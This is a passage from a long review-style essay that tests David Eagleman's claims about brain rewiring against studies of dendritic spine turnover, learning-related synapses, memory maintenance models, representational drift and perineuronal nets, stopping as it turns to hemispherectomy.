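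The dispute matters less for Eagleman's argument than it might seem. Even at the thinned-skull rate of 2.7% in two days, a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 500 million synapses, would gain about 80 new ones every second. But the higher figures don't show a cortex in complete flux, because even Trachtenberg and colleagues found half of the spines still in place after a month.

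### The hippocampus

The hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories of events, lies beneath the cortex and cannot be seen through either kind of window. Attardo and colleagues implanted a glass tube above hippocampal area CA1 and lowered a very thin lens into the tube. They followed 60 dendrites in four mice.

Their main difficulty was that spines in CA1 stand so close together that two neighbours can look like one. In tissue slices, the researchers compared their images with those from a microscope with almost nine times the resolution. Of 151 spines that looked single, 23% were two spines and 6% were three. Merging makes spines seem more stable than they are, because a merged blob disappears only when all the spines in it have gone. A new spine that grows close to where an old one stood can also be mistaken for the old one.

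In the raw images, 46% of the spines appeared to be present at every session over the three weeks. Attardo and colleagues simulated images of dendrites with different mixtures of permanent and short-lived spines, blurred them as their microscope would, and looked for the mixture that best reproduced their observations. The best match, like dendrite A, had no permanent spines and a mean spine lifetime of about 10 days. Only about 12% of the original spines on such a dendrite would survive for 21 days, so the estimate depends heavily on the correction for blurring.

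There is still reason to believe that few or no spines in CA1 are permanent. When the same analysis was applied to published data from the somatosensory cortex, where spines are sparser, about 60% still came out as stable over very long periods, so the method does not make all spines look impermanent. Models with some permanent spines in CA1 also fitted reasonably well, though less well than the best model, and any permanent group would have to be much smaller than in the cortex.

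Newer data do not quite fit the simplest version of the model, in which every spine is equally likely to disappear at any moment, whatever its age. Klimmt, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses*, tracked spines in the same area for 13 days. Spines present on the first day outlasted those that appeared later by an average of 2.7 days within a 12-day window. Merging might explain some of this difference, since a spot already there on the first day is more likely to contain several spines than one that has just appeared. Still, the 10-day lifetime is better read as an average for CA1 than as a constant for every spine.

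### Old age

In mice, the brain's wiring becomes more stable over the first months of adult life, but this trend does not continue after early adulthood. Mostany and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 spines in the somatosensory cortex of mice aged from under one month to over 20 months, which is close to the end of a mouse's life. Old mice gained and lost more spines per micrometre than young adults, but they also had about 65% more spines per micrometre, so the share that turned over in four days was about a fifth in both groups.

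Very short-lived and very long-lived spines were both rarer in old mice than in mature mice (aged 8 to 15 months), and more spines lasted for weeks. A new spine had a 55% chance of surviving for a month in old mice, compared with 12% in mature mice. But a smaller share of spines lasted for many months in the old mice (41% against 53%). On the curves that Mostany and colleagues fitted, old mice would keep about 64% of their spines over 30 days and about 42% over 120 days, while mature mice would keep about 55% and 53%.

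Mostany and colleagues suspect that this leaves old animals with fewer spines free for new learning and fewer that can hold on to old memories. They did not test the mice's learning or memory, so this remains a guess. The 2020 thinned-skull study found much lower turnover at every age, with 3.9% of spines forming over two days in old mice. Both results fit Eagleman's claim that rewiring continues throughout life.

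### Boutons and inhibitory synapses

Spines are the receiving half of a synapse, and the sending half sits in a bouton, a small swelling on the axon. Mostany and colleagues tracked 2,764 boutons in the same region and cite earlier work in which boutons were much more stable than spines in ordinary adult mice. In their old mice, about 15% of boutons were new after four days, compared with about 20% of spines. New boutons, like new spines, survived much better in old mice, where 52% lasted a month, compared with 14% in mature mice.

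One half of a synapse can be more stable than the other. Trachtenberg and colleagues observed an example in each of two animals. A bouton stayed in place while a spine from a nearby dendrite touched it and withdrew, and on a later day a different spine from the same dendrite touched it. Counting spines would give one loss and two gains, but the same two neurons were in contact at the beginning and at the end. Some of what researchers count as rewiring may therefore be neurons losing and then renewing a connection with the same partner.

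Inhibitory synapses mostly lack spines, so researchers have to make them visible in another way. Klimmt and colleagues attached a green fluorescent label to gephyrin, a protein on the receiving side of these synapses, and tracked the synapses in CA1 for 13 days. Those on the cell body were the least stable. Within a 12-day window, synapses on the dendrites lasted 4.8 days longer on average than those on the cell body, and synapses at the start of the axon, where the neuron's pulses begin, lasted 3.8 days longer.

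A synapse that slid sideways could be mistaken for one loss and one gain. To rule this out, Klimmt and colleagues photographed 120 inhibitory synapses every 10 minutes and found that those on the cell body moved no more than the others. They also found that, among those present at the start, inhibitory synapses on dendrites survived about as well as spines, but newly formed inhibitory synapses disappeared sooner than new spines. A neuron's inhibitory connections therefore change as well as its excitatory ones, and Fauth and colleagues report that the two kinds of rewiring are often coordinated.

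### Whole circuits and human brains

All of these studies track pieces of neurons. A new spine shows that a neuron has probably gained an input, but usually not which neuron the input comes from. Electron microscopists can map every connection in a block of tissue, but only once, because the animal is dead. According to Fauth and colleagues, the central difficulty of the field is that researchers have static images of whole circuits and time-lapse images of small parts, but nobody has yet followed the complete wiring of a mammalian circuit as it changes. Claims about how far a network has rewired itself are therefore extrapolated from a few dendrites.

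Those dendrites are not a random sample either. *Pyramidal Neurons in Different Cortical Layers Exhibit Distinct Dynamics and Plasticity* (2017) notes that most imaging has covered the layer-5 pyramidal neurons of the cortex, largely because mice with fluorescent neurons of that type are easy to get. Through a cortical window, researchers usually see only the ends of those neurons' dendrites near the surface. Because the cortex and hippocampus differ, researchers cannot assume that the rest of the brain behaves like these dendrites.

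The evidence for humans is thin. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex*, extended long-term two-photon imaging to monkeys, but the method requires fluorescent neurons and a window in the skull, so researchers will not use it on healthy people. They can count spines in human brains after death, though Mostany and colleagues warn that illness and delays in preserving the tissue may distort the counts. Even a perfect count would not reveal turnover, because it captures only one moment. In Trachtenberg and colleagues' mice, spine density held steady while a fifth of the spines came and went each day.

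## Whether new synapses store what is learned

Eagleman's second premise is that the brain learns by gaining and losing synapses. Daily turnover alone doesn't show this, because synapses could come and go without storing anything. The usual evidence comes from two studies that *Nature* published back to back in December 2009. Both groups taught mice a new movement, imaged the motor cortex through a thinned skull, and compared the spines before and after.

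### Spines that appear with a new skill

In *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2009) trained one-month-old mice to reach for a single seed with one forelimb. (A different Xu led the comparison of skull windows.) Most of the mice improved for about four days and then levelled off. Within an hour of the first session, new spines in the part of the cortex that controls the limb equalled 10.6% of the previous day's total, compared with 4.7% in untrained mice.

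Exercise alone does not explain the difference. Mice that reached for a seed too far away to grasp grew no more spines than untrained mice. The same was true of mice that reached for days without learning to grasp. In the mice that did learn, the number of successful reaches in the first session accounted for about 77% of the variation in how many spines formed.

From the second day, trained mice also lost more spines than untrained ones, and by day 16 their spine density was back to normal, so the circuit had exchanged some connections for others. The new spines were also unusually durable. The table shows how many of the spines formed in the first four days were still there later.

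| Day | Trained mice | Untrained mice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 55% | 26% |
| 16 | 51% | 19% |
| 120 | 42% | 14% |

When Xu and colleagues retrained mice after a four-month break, the mice reached well from the first day and grew no extra spines. Learning a new task, handling thin strands of pasta, did produce extra spines. About 96% of the surviving spines from the reaching task lasted through the pasta training, so Xu and colleagues infer that the brain stores different skills in different sets of synapses.

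Yang, Pan and Gan, in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, trained mice on a rotarod, a horizontal rod that spins faster and faster until the mouse falls off. After two days, new spines amounting to about 5–7% of the total had appeared in the motor cortex. Running on a rod that turned at a slow, constant speed had no such effect. After the first two days, more of the same training did not raise spine formation, but making the mice run backwards did. New sensory experience also raised it. Mice grew extra spines in the barrel cortex when the researchers hung strings of beads in their cages, but not if their whiskers had been trimmed.

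The two groups disagree about how many new spines last. Yang and colleagues found that more than 75% disappeared within two weeks. Of 42 spines that formed during two days of rotarod training, only two remained three months later. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 16%, but even 16% is far below the 42% that Xu and colleagues found after four months.

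Part of the gap must come from the length of training, since Xu and colleagues' mice practised for 16 days, and Yang and colleagues found that longer training preserved more new spines. Xu and colleagues also compared images taken four days apart, so they missed any new spines that formed and vanished in between. But even their untrained mice kept 14% of their new spines, about three times the share in Yang and colleagues' trained mice.

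The word "lifelong" in Yang and colleagues' title is based on extrapolation. They fitted curves to less than two years of data and estimated that the most durable new spines last 73 to 80 months on average, about twice a mouse's lifespan. On that estimate, the spines that form over two days of learning and survive to the end of life make up about 0.04% of all spines, which is still around two million in a mouse's cortex.

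### What the correlations leave open

Yang and colleagues found that the share of spines that formed in the first two days and were still there on day 7 correlated strongly with how well a mouse ran that day (r = 0.93). The total number of new spines on day 7 did not correlate with performance (r = −0.13). Keeping the early spines therefore seems to matter more than growing a lot of them.

However, the loss of old spines correlated with performance just as closely (r = 0.94). These correlations alone don't show whether the mice ran better because of the spines they kept, the spines they lost, or something else. For instance, intense activity in the motor cortex might both improve running and destabilize spines.

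Later work supports the basic finding but not every detail. *Presynaptic supervision of cortical spine dynamics in motor learning*, a 2022 study of 20 mice, again found a correlation between spine formation and skill at reaching for seeds. *Deficit in Motor Training-Induced Clustering, but Not Stabilization, of New Dendritic Spines* confirmed that training produces extra spines and stabilises them. But in its normal mice, the trained side of the brain lost fewer old spines after one day than the untrained side, whereas Xu and colleagues saw no change that early. That paper suggests that the choice of control may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues compared trained mice with untrained mice.

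### Shrinking the spines that learning enlarged

To test whether a skill depends on particular spines, researchers have to alter those spines without altering their neighbours. Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues did this in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (2015). *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) explains how their tool works.

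The tool is an artificial protein. One part is Rac1, which reshapes a spine's internal skeleton, in a form that is active unless blocked. A light-sensitive cap blocks it until blue light makes the cap unfold. Another part comes from PSD-95, a structural protein that growing synapses take up much faster than small, stable ones do. The tool's gene also carries a signal that directs production of the protein to stretches of dendrite with active synapses. The protein therefore collects in spines that have recently grown or appeared, and blue light makes those spines shrink.

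The researchers put the tool into the motor cortex of mice and trained them on the rotarod. The mice improved, then lost much of the improvement when the researchers shone blue light on the cortex. The mice that had learned the most also lost the most. Light had no such effect on mice without the tool, so the light alone did not cause the loss. It also did not harm the rotarod skill when the labelled spines in the same area came from learning a different movement. This last control is the most convincing because it shows that the damage depended on which spines shrank.

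The spines involved were a small minority. UNC School of Medicine's *erasing memories of mice with a beam of light* reports about 100 labelled spines in each of 10–20% of neurons. According to *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, light disrupted the skill when applied immediately after training or a day later, but not two days later. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues think that by the second day the tool was labelling spines that had grown spontaneously. The skill may also have come to depend on other synapses by then.

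The experiment is strong evidence that the skill depended on recent changes at synapses. It is weaker evidence for rewiring, because the tool labels enlarged old spines as well as new ones. When the researchers retrained mice after shrinking their spines, many of the same spines grew again. Those connections must have survived the light, so at least part of what the mice lost was connection strength. Testing Eagleman's premise directly would require removing only the new synapses and leaving the strengthened old ones unchanged.

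Hoshiba and colleagues also describe an experiment from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory that separates memory from the strengthening of synapses. The researchers gave mice a shock in a particular box, then a drug that blocks protein production, which prevented the lasting strengthening of synapses. When the mice were returned to the box, they behaved as though they had forgotten the shock. But when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during the shock, the mice froze in fear. Some path from those neurons to the fear response must have survived without the usual strengthening. The path might consist of new connections, but it might equally have existed before the shock.

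### The wiring of a fear memory

If learning wires together the neurons that are active during it, the extra connections should be visible under an electron microscope. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for them. An engram is the physical trace of a memory.

Researchers placed mice in an unfamiliar box and shocked their feet. Neurons that were strongly active around that time made an enzyme that later showed up as a dark stain under the microscope. About 9% of the neurons in two connected areas of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, made this enzyme, compared with 2.5% in untrained mice. A week later, they imaged blocks of CA1, each with about 200,000 synapses, and traced axons arriving from CA3. Other mice explored the same box without a shock.

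The researchers found no sign that labelled neurons connected preferentially with one another. About 85% of the contacts made by labelled CA3 axons were with unlabelled CA1 neurons, as were a similar share of those made by unlabelled axons. Labelled and unlabelled CA1 neurons also had the same spine density.

The labelled axons did differ in how many spines their boutons contacted. Most boutons contact a single spine, but some contact several, usually on different dendrites. These multi-spine boutons were about 1.6 times as common on labelled axons as on unlabelled ones. On labelled axons, 26% of them contacted more than two spines, compared with 11% on unlabelled axons. Overall, labelled axons contacted about 19% more spines per bouton. None of these differences appeared in the mice that had explored the box without a shock.

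Neurons that were active during learning apparently gained connections with active and inactive partners alike. Comparing spine counts on labelled and unlabelled dendrites would not have revealed this gain, because the extra contacts were spread over both.

Connection strength followed the same pattern. Spines that received input from labelled axons were about 1.3 times as large as the others, whether or not the receiving neuron had been active. Under the simple Hebbian rule, only synapses between two active neurons should have grown.

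Uytiepo and colleagues largely acknowledge the study's limits. They examined three shocked mice and two unshocked ones at a single moment, so they inferred change by comparing cells rather than observing it. Earlier light-microscope studies found that CA3 and CA1 neurons active in the same learning did connect preferentially at earlier times. Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that a Hebbian phase may come first and give way to the pattern they saw. Their label marks only neurons above a certain level of activity, so some of the "inactive" partners may have taken part at a lower level.

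The result is mixed for Eagleman. It supports the idea that an experience can leave an animal with different wiring a week later, but it counts against the popular version, in which a memory is a group of neurons that have grown connections to each other.

### Changes that need no activity

Rewiring mostly continues when researchers silence neurons, which counts against the idea that experience drives it. In *Abnormal intrinsic dynamics of dendritic spines in a fragile X syndrome mouse*, researchers infused the visual cortex of adult mice with drugs that block the signals neurons use to communicate, and spines kept forming and disappearing. *Environmental enrichment enhances patterning and remodeling of synaptic nanoarchitecture* cites work in which intact synapses formed even where neurons released no transmitter.

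The sizes of existing synapses drift in the same way. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* followed synapses between rat neurons in a dish and found that they kept changing after the researchers had silenced the network. *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* reports that large synapses tend to shrink and small ones tend to grow, so the range of sizes stays the same even as individual synapses change.

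*Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling* (Dvorkin and Ziv, 2016) estimates how much of this change is unrelated to experience. One axon often makes two synapses on the same neuron. Both synapses receive the same pulses and sit on the same cell, so they have nearly the same history. If history determines size, the two should grow and shrink together.

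One study tested whether synapses with a shared history change together, using networks of rat cortical neurons in a dish. It attached a fluorescent label to PSD-95 and measured the label's brightness at each synapse every half hour. Over two days, a typical synapse's brightness varied over a range equal to 37% of its average. For 92 pairs of synapses with the same axon and the same receiving neuron, the average correlation between their changes was only 0.17. It was 0.06 for synapses with different axons, so sharing a history made a small difference.

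From their experiments, which also included networks divided into modules to make the neurons' histories more distinct, Dvorkin and Ziv made what they call a conservative estimate:

- about 40% of the change in size came from the specific history of the synapse;
- about 10% came from processes that affected the whole cell;
- about 50% was spontaneous and particular to each synapse.

In a rougher check, silencing the network reduced the typical range from 37% to about 23%, so more than half of it remained. Dvorkin and Ziv caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because silencing also triggers homeostatic growth.

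These percentages describe changes in the size of synapses in a dish, not how many synapses form or disappear without activity, and the figures might differ in a living brain. No later study seems to have produced a comparable breakdown for rewiring in a living animal. Fauth and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet predict exactly where or when a synapse will form or disappear, so they have to treat both events as random. Some of this apparent randomness may have causes that are not yet known.

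Rewiring could help learning even if new connections formed truly at random, because the brain could keep the ones that help. The two 2009 studies fit this picture quite well. New spines form all the time in untrained mice, training makes them last longer, and performance correlates with the survival of early spines. Random *loss* is harder to reconcile with storage, because it removes useful connections along with useless ones. In the computer model in *Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning*, though, spontaneous changes have the benefit of stopping Hebbian strengthening from spreading to synapses indiscriminately.

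### How much a choice of connections could store

Wiring can hold information because a neuron uses only some of the connections available to it. In *Cortical rewiring and information storage* (2004), Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda calculated how much information it can hold. They started from potential synapses, the places where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite for a spine to bridge the gap. In the cortex, roughly a fifth of these places hold an actual synapse.

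Suppose a dendrite has 10 potential synapses and fills two of them. There are 45 ways to choose two from 10, so the choice can carry log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, which is 2.7 bits for each actual synapse. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) With 20 actual synapses among 100 potential ones, the figure rises to 3.4 bits each.

For a large number of places N, of which a fraction f hold synapses, the whole pattern can carry about N × H(f) bits, where

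H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

Dividing by the number of actual synapses, fN, gives H(f)/f bits per synapse. At f = 0.2, H(f) is 0.722, which gives 3.6 bits per synapse.

| Fraction of places filled (f) | Bits per place | Bits per actual synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A sparse brain stores more per synapse, which matters if each synapse takes a lot of resources to maintain. In the last row, every place already has a synapse, so the choice of places can't store any information. The same is true of a dense artificial layer, which has to store everything it learns in its weights.

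The figure is an upper limit on what wiring could store. It assumes that learning can fill or empty each place independently, that every pattern with the right number of synapses is equally likely, and that different patterns have different effects. If an axon passes the same dendrite at three places, moving a synapse from one place to another may change almost nothing, in which case the three places offer less choice than the formula assumes.

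The formula also applies only if synapses stay where learning put them. If a tenth of the synapses disappear and the same number form at random in empty places, then with f = 0.2 the information the wiring carries about the original pattern drops from 3.6 to about 2.5 bits per original synapse. If half are replaced, it drops to about 0.4 bits. Spontaneous turnover could therefore erase much of this information, though the loss should be smaller if the synapses that matter last longer than the rest, as the new spines did in Xu and colleagues' trained mice.

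The strength of a synapse can also store information. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues used an electron microscope to find pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus that the same axon had made on the same dendrite. The two spines in a pair were nearly the same size, although sizes across the tissue varied about sixtyfold. The researchers took the small difference within pairs as a measure of how precisely synapse size is set. At that precision, the full range includes about 26 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

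This reasoning relies on the same kind of natural experiment as Dvorkin and Ziv's, but the two studies' results conflict. Dvorkin and Ziv found that the sizes of paired synapses matched rather poorly, and they cite electron microscopy of the mouse cortex that supports this. Synapse size may be set more precisely in the hippocampus, though Bartol and colleagues had few pairs to measure. Drift is a problem here too. If 26 sizes are spread evenly over a sixtyfold range, each is about 17% larger than the one below it, and a synapse that varied as much as those in Dvorkin and Ziv's dishes would cross two or three of these steps in two days.

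Taken at face value, the estimates of 3.6 bits per synapse for wiring and 4.7 for size suggest that neither form of storage is negligible. However, it would be wrong to add them to get 8.3 bits per synapse, because the two figures come from different brain regions, the 26 sizes are not equally common, and larger spines last longer, so a synapse's size is not independent of whether it will still exist next month.

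## How memories last while synapses are replaced

The mice that Xu and colleagues trained were still good at reaching for seeds after a four-month break, even though more than half of the spines from their first days of practice had gone. This is puzzling if a brain stores what it learns in its connections, because replacing the connections should then erase the learning. The same puzzle arises inside a single synapse, whose protein molecules wear out and are replaced while its strength stays roughly the same.

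In their 2026 review, Fauth and colleagues describe three ways a memory might survive while synapses are replaced. The brain might keep a stable core of synapses. Two neurons might stay linked while individual synapses between them form and disappear. Or a group of neurons might keep working together even as its members connect to different neurons.

### A stable core

The simplest possibility is that memories are held in synapses that last. The cortex has enough long-lasting spines for this, about 60% of the total in the data that Attardo and colleagues reanalysed. Learning could also add synapses to this lasting group, because it enlarges spines and larger spines last longer.

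But a spine can last for months without storing any particular memory. The idea also fits the hippocampus badly, since the model that best matched the spines in area CA1 had no permanent ones. Attardo and colleagues reply that the hippocampus may not need permanent spines, because a new memory in mice depends on it for only three or four weeks. But at the turnover they estimate, most of the synapses that first held a memory would be gone within three weeks.

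### Pairs of neurons with several contacts

Neurons in the cortex often make several contacts with the same partner. Suppose that contacts between two neurons come and go independently, with a new one appearing every two days on average and each lasting 10 days on average. The number of contacts then fluctuates around five, and the pair is unconnected e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the time. If a new contact appeared only every 10 days on average, the mean would be one and the pair would be unconnected e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the time.

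A pair with a mean of five therefore almost always stays in touch, even though only about one in 20 of its original contacts survives for a month. This looks like a memory that outlives its synapses, but it stores nothing. Take a second pair that follows the same rules and starts with no contacts. After t days it will have on average

5 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

contacts, which is 3.2 after 10 days and 4.8 after 30. By then, counting contacts would hardly help anyone to tell which pair had been connected at the start. The difference between the pairs fades exactly as fast as the original contacts disappear.

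Different rates of formation would keep the pairs' numbers of contacts different, but whatever set the rates would then be storing the memory. For the contacts themselves to store it, their formation or survival must depend on the contacts already there. Suppose that contacts still last 10 days when a pair has three or more, but only one day when it has one or two. A pair with five contacts gains and loses one every two days, as before. A pair with one contact also gains one every two days but loses them at a rate of one a day, so it tends to fall back to zero. Both pairs follow the same rules, but they tend to stay different because they started with different numbers of contacts.

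In *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage*, Fauth, Wörgötter and Tetzlaff (2015) simulated 500 connections of this kind, with removal rates that made each one settle near either zero or five contacts. They measured how much information the current number of contacts gave about the starting number. When connections could settle near only one number, this information vanished in about the time it takes to replace a synapse. When they could settle near either of two numbers, the exact starting number was soon lost, but whether the two neurons had been connected remained detectable for roughly a hundred times longer.

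Learning in this model was also 100 to 1,000 times faster than forgetting. Strong stimulation temporarily leaves a connection with only one stable state, so it moves there quickly. Once the stimulation stops, the connection can return to its old state only through an unlikely run of gains or losses.

The number of synapses between two neurons could affect how long each synapse lasts, even though a synapse cannot detect that number directly. A neuron with many synapses onto another is better at making it fire. Hebbian change then strengthens those synapses, and stronger synapses last longer.

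Some evidence supports this account. When researchers count contacts between cortical neurons, they find a large group of pairs with none and a smaller group with several, as the model requires. The model also reproduces Xu and colleagues' finding that retrained mice grow no extra spines, if training is assumed to have strengthened 0.65% of connections and weakened 4.35%. But a stable core would also explain the retraining result, since many of the spines from the first training were still there.

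The hippocampus is another problem for this account. Attardo and colleagues cite evidence that 75–80% of the connections from area CA3 to CA1 consist of a single synapse, with no others to support it. Storing memories in pairs of neurons also reduces capacity. Fauth, Wörgötter and Tetzlaff calculate that a pair can keep at most one bit for long (connected or not), whereas earlier estimates gave two or three bits for the placement of a single synapse.

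### Groups of neurons and replay

A group of neurons can tolerate much more synapse replacement than a pair can. For example, in a group of 30 neurons that all excite one another, with an average of five contacts from each neuron to each of the others, every neuron receives about 145 contacts from the rest. If contacts come and go independently, the number from any one partner typically varies by about 45% of its average, but the total varies by only about 8%. As long as each neuron gets enough input from the group, it matters little which members provide it. Neuroscientists call such a group a cell assembly. Activity in part of it can spread to the rest, which is how a fragment of a memory might bring back the whole.

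Something still has to maintain the total. *Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover* (Fauth and van Rossum, 2019) describes a simulation in which the assemblies maintain themselves. The program first stimulates several groups of neurons in turn. Neurons in the same group are active together, so the synapses between them strengthen and survive longer, and the groups become assemblies. The program then alternates between sensory phases, with rapidly changing random input, and rest phases, with no input.

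During rest, an assembly's internal connections are strong enough to activate it spontaneously. Its synapses then fatigue, activity drops, and another assembly can become active. Each burst strengthens the synapses inside the assembly, which protects them from removal. About 10% of these synapses were replaced each day, yet the assemblies grew stronger. Immediately after learning, the network began to make more errors when more than 15% of a cue was wrong. After about 12 days with regular rest, it could recall the pattern from much less accurate cues.

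Without rest phases, the assemblies decayed within days. Fauth and van Rossum then kept the rest phases but stopped all rewiring after learning, so that only the strengths of synapses could change. The assemblies survived for several days, until a long sensory phase after about 100 hours weakened them too much to reactivate. In this model, rewiring helped preserve the memories because it let the assemblies build up extra connections before the long sensory phase.

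Something similar happens in real brains during sleep and quiet rest, when patterns of activity from earlier learning recur without the original experience. Neuroscientists call this replay. Fauth and colleagues regard replay in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, as essential for consolidating memories. They suggest that the repetition gives slowly forming synapses time to stabilise, while unrelated synapses weaken or disappear, particularly during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. It is still unknown how replay acts on the molecules that build and remove synapses.

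It is also unclear how much the cortex depends on the hippocampus to start replay. Fauth and van Rossum point to the patient H.M., who kept many old memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides. They infer that the cortex, like their assemblies, can maintain memories without replay driven by the hippocampus.

Most of the support for the theory that groups of neurons hold memories comes from simulations. Uytiepo and colleagues mapped the wiring in mice a week after the animals had learned a fear, and did not find the dense connections within the group that appear in simulation. This fits the theory poorly, although the connections may have existed earlier.

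The simulations also differ on which rule is needed to build an assembly. Fauth and colleagues cite one in which neurons rewired by a homeostatic rule alone. Stimulated neurons first lost a few synapses. When the stimulation stopped and their activity fell, they all grew new ones at the same time, so they often connected to each other. These assemblies also formed much faster than they faded.

### Drifting responses and stable behaviour

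If connections change while a memory survives, the neural activity that goes with the memory might change too. Researchers have found such changes in several brain areas. In what they call representational drift, different neurons gradually come to respond to the same thing while behaviour towards it doesn't change.

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded from the main cortical area for smell in mice. They cemented fine electrodes in place and followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days they presented four or eight odours, seven times each. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses throughout, although the share that responded to any given odour barely changed. They also trained a simple program to identify the odour from activity in the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff. It was right 74% of the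 time on the first day but only 33% of the time on day 32. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

In a further test, the researchers paired one odour with electric shocks. The mice kept trying to escape from that odour and not from others, but their neural responses to it drifted about as fast as their responses to the other odours. Daily exposure to an odour did slow the drift, from 0.9 to 0.4 degrees a day on a scale where 90 degrees means that two patterns of activity are unrelated. The drift sped up again when the exposure stopped.

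The mice may have recognised the dangerous odour through another part of the brain, a possibility Schoonover and colleagues raise. A similar explanation is harder to argue for the parietal cortex, which Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) studied in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*. Their mice ran through a virtual maze in which wall colour signalled the correct turn. Suppressing the parietal cortex cut correct choices from about 85% to just above chance, though the suppression may have spread to neighbouring areas. Yet only about 2% of the neurons that indicated the correct turn did so on every day the researchers could identify them.

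Even so, a program trained on the activity of many of these neurons on one day could do better than chance more than a week later. Most neurons that changed had gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, and fewer than 5% had switched to the opposite preference. Changes can also cancel out. If a later stage adds the activity of two neurons, the sum stays the same when one falls by three pulses a second and the other rises by three. Driscoll and colleagues expect that over longer periods the later stage would have to adjust as well.

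Rewiring may cause the drift, but nobody has shown that it does. Both are fast in the hippocampus, where CA1's map of an animal's surroundings changes almost completely in about a month, close to the time CA1's spines take to turn over. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) proposes a causal link and acknowledges that the key experiments are missing. Researchers would need to measure turnover and drift in the same neurons, then change one and see whether the other changes.

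Drift may have other causes. The model in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* produces drift solely by changing how easily neurons fire. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* raises the possibility that drift also arises because animals take in the same stimulus differently from one day to the next.

The strongest evidence against a purely random process comes from GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*. They inhibited neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus upstream of CA1, while animals repeatedly explored familiar virtual environments, and drift in CA1 fell markedly. Spontaneous turnover within CA1 therefore cannot fully explain the drift. Rewiring may still contribute, since input from the dentate gyrus could influence which synapses change.

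### What holds change back

A brain that rewired itself equally easily everywhere would struggle to keep memories. Synapses themselves provide some of the stability. Larger spines survive longer, as do spines that have already lasted a long time. Spines may become more stable as synapses mature, or some may be more stable from the start and so survive to old age. Fauth and colleagues leave both explanations open, but doubt that a spine has any direct way to track its age.

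Other restraints apply to whole circuits. Experience reshapes some circuits much more readily during critical periods early in life than it does later. For example, if a young animal has one eye covered, its visual cortex shifts towards responding to the other eye, but the same treatment has much less effect in an adult. This fits Eagleman's remark that the visual cortex "cements itself into place", although the loss of plasticity is partly reversible.

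Part of it consists of perineuronal nets, dense meshes of protein and sugar chains that form around some neurons and enclose the synapses on them. Several brain areas depend on these nets to close their critical periods, according to *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* (Carulli and Verhaagen, 2021). Dissolving the nets with the enzyme chondroitinase in the visual cortex of adult rodents partly restored the response to covering an eye, though *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* calls the effect modest. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists other brakes on plasticity, including signals from myelin, the fatty insulation around axons.

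Removing the nets can weaken retention of a memory, as an experiment on blinking shows. Researchers repeatedly gave mice a signal followed by a puff of air to the eye, until the mice blinked at the signal alone. This learning depends on a region deep in the cerebellum where nets surround many neurons. *Cerebellar plasticity and associative memories are controlled by perineuronal nets* (2020) reports that the nets thinned while the mice were learning and recovered once the memory was fully acquired. When the researchers digested the nets with the enzyme, the mice learned better. However, they retained the response slightly less well about three weeks later, according to the review *The extracellular matrix and perineuronal nets in memory*.

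The loss was small, so the nets cannot be the only thing that preserves this memory. The nets also thin during ordinary learning, so the brain seems to loosen this restraint to allow change and tighten it again afterwards. Eagleman's idea of layers that change at different speeds requires a mechanism of this sort.

For fear memories, the nets seem to matter more. In young animals, repeating a warning signal without the shock can erase a learned fear, whereas in adults the fear tends to come back. *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* (2009) reports that dissolving the nets in the amygdala, a region central to fear, made it possible to erase fears in adults in the same way, if the animals learned those fears after the treatment. Erasing a fear would be welcome after a trauma but dangerous if the animal had learned to avoid a real threat.

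## Whether brain regions can take over new functions

Eagleman's most striking examples concern his third premise, that whole brain regions can take on new functions. He compares the brain to the Earth's surface, where the continents seem fixed but drift over long periods. Neuroscientists call this claimed change of function cortical reorganisation, and some now deny that it happens.

### The case for takeover

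In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Eagleman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that children under about seven are "fine" afterwards, apart from a slight limp, because the brain rewires itself "with the available real estate".

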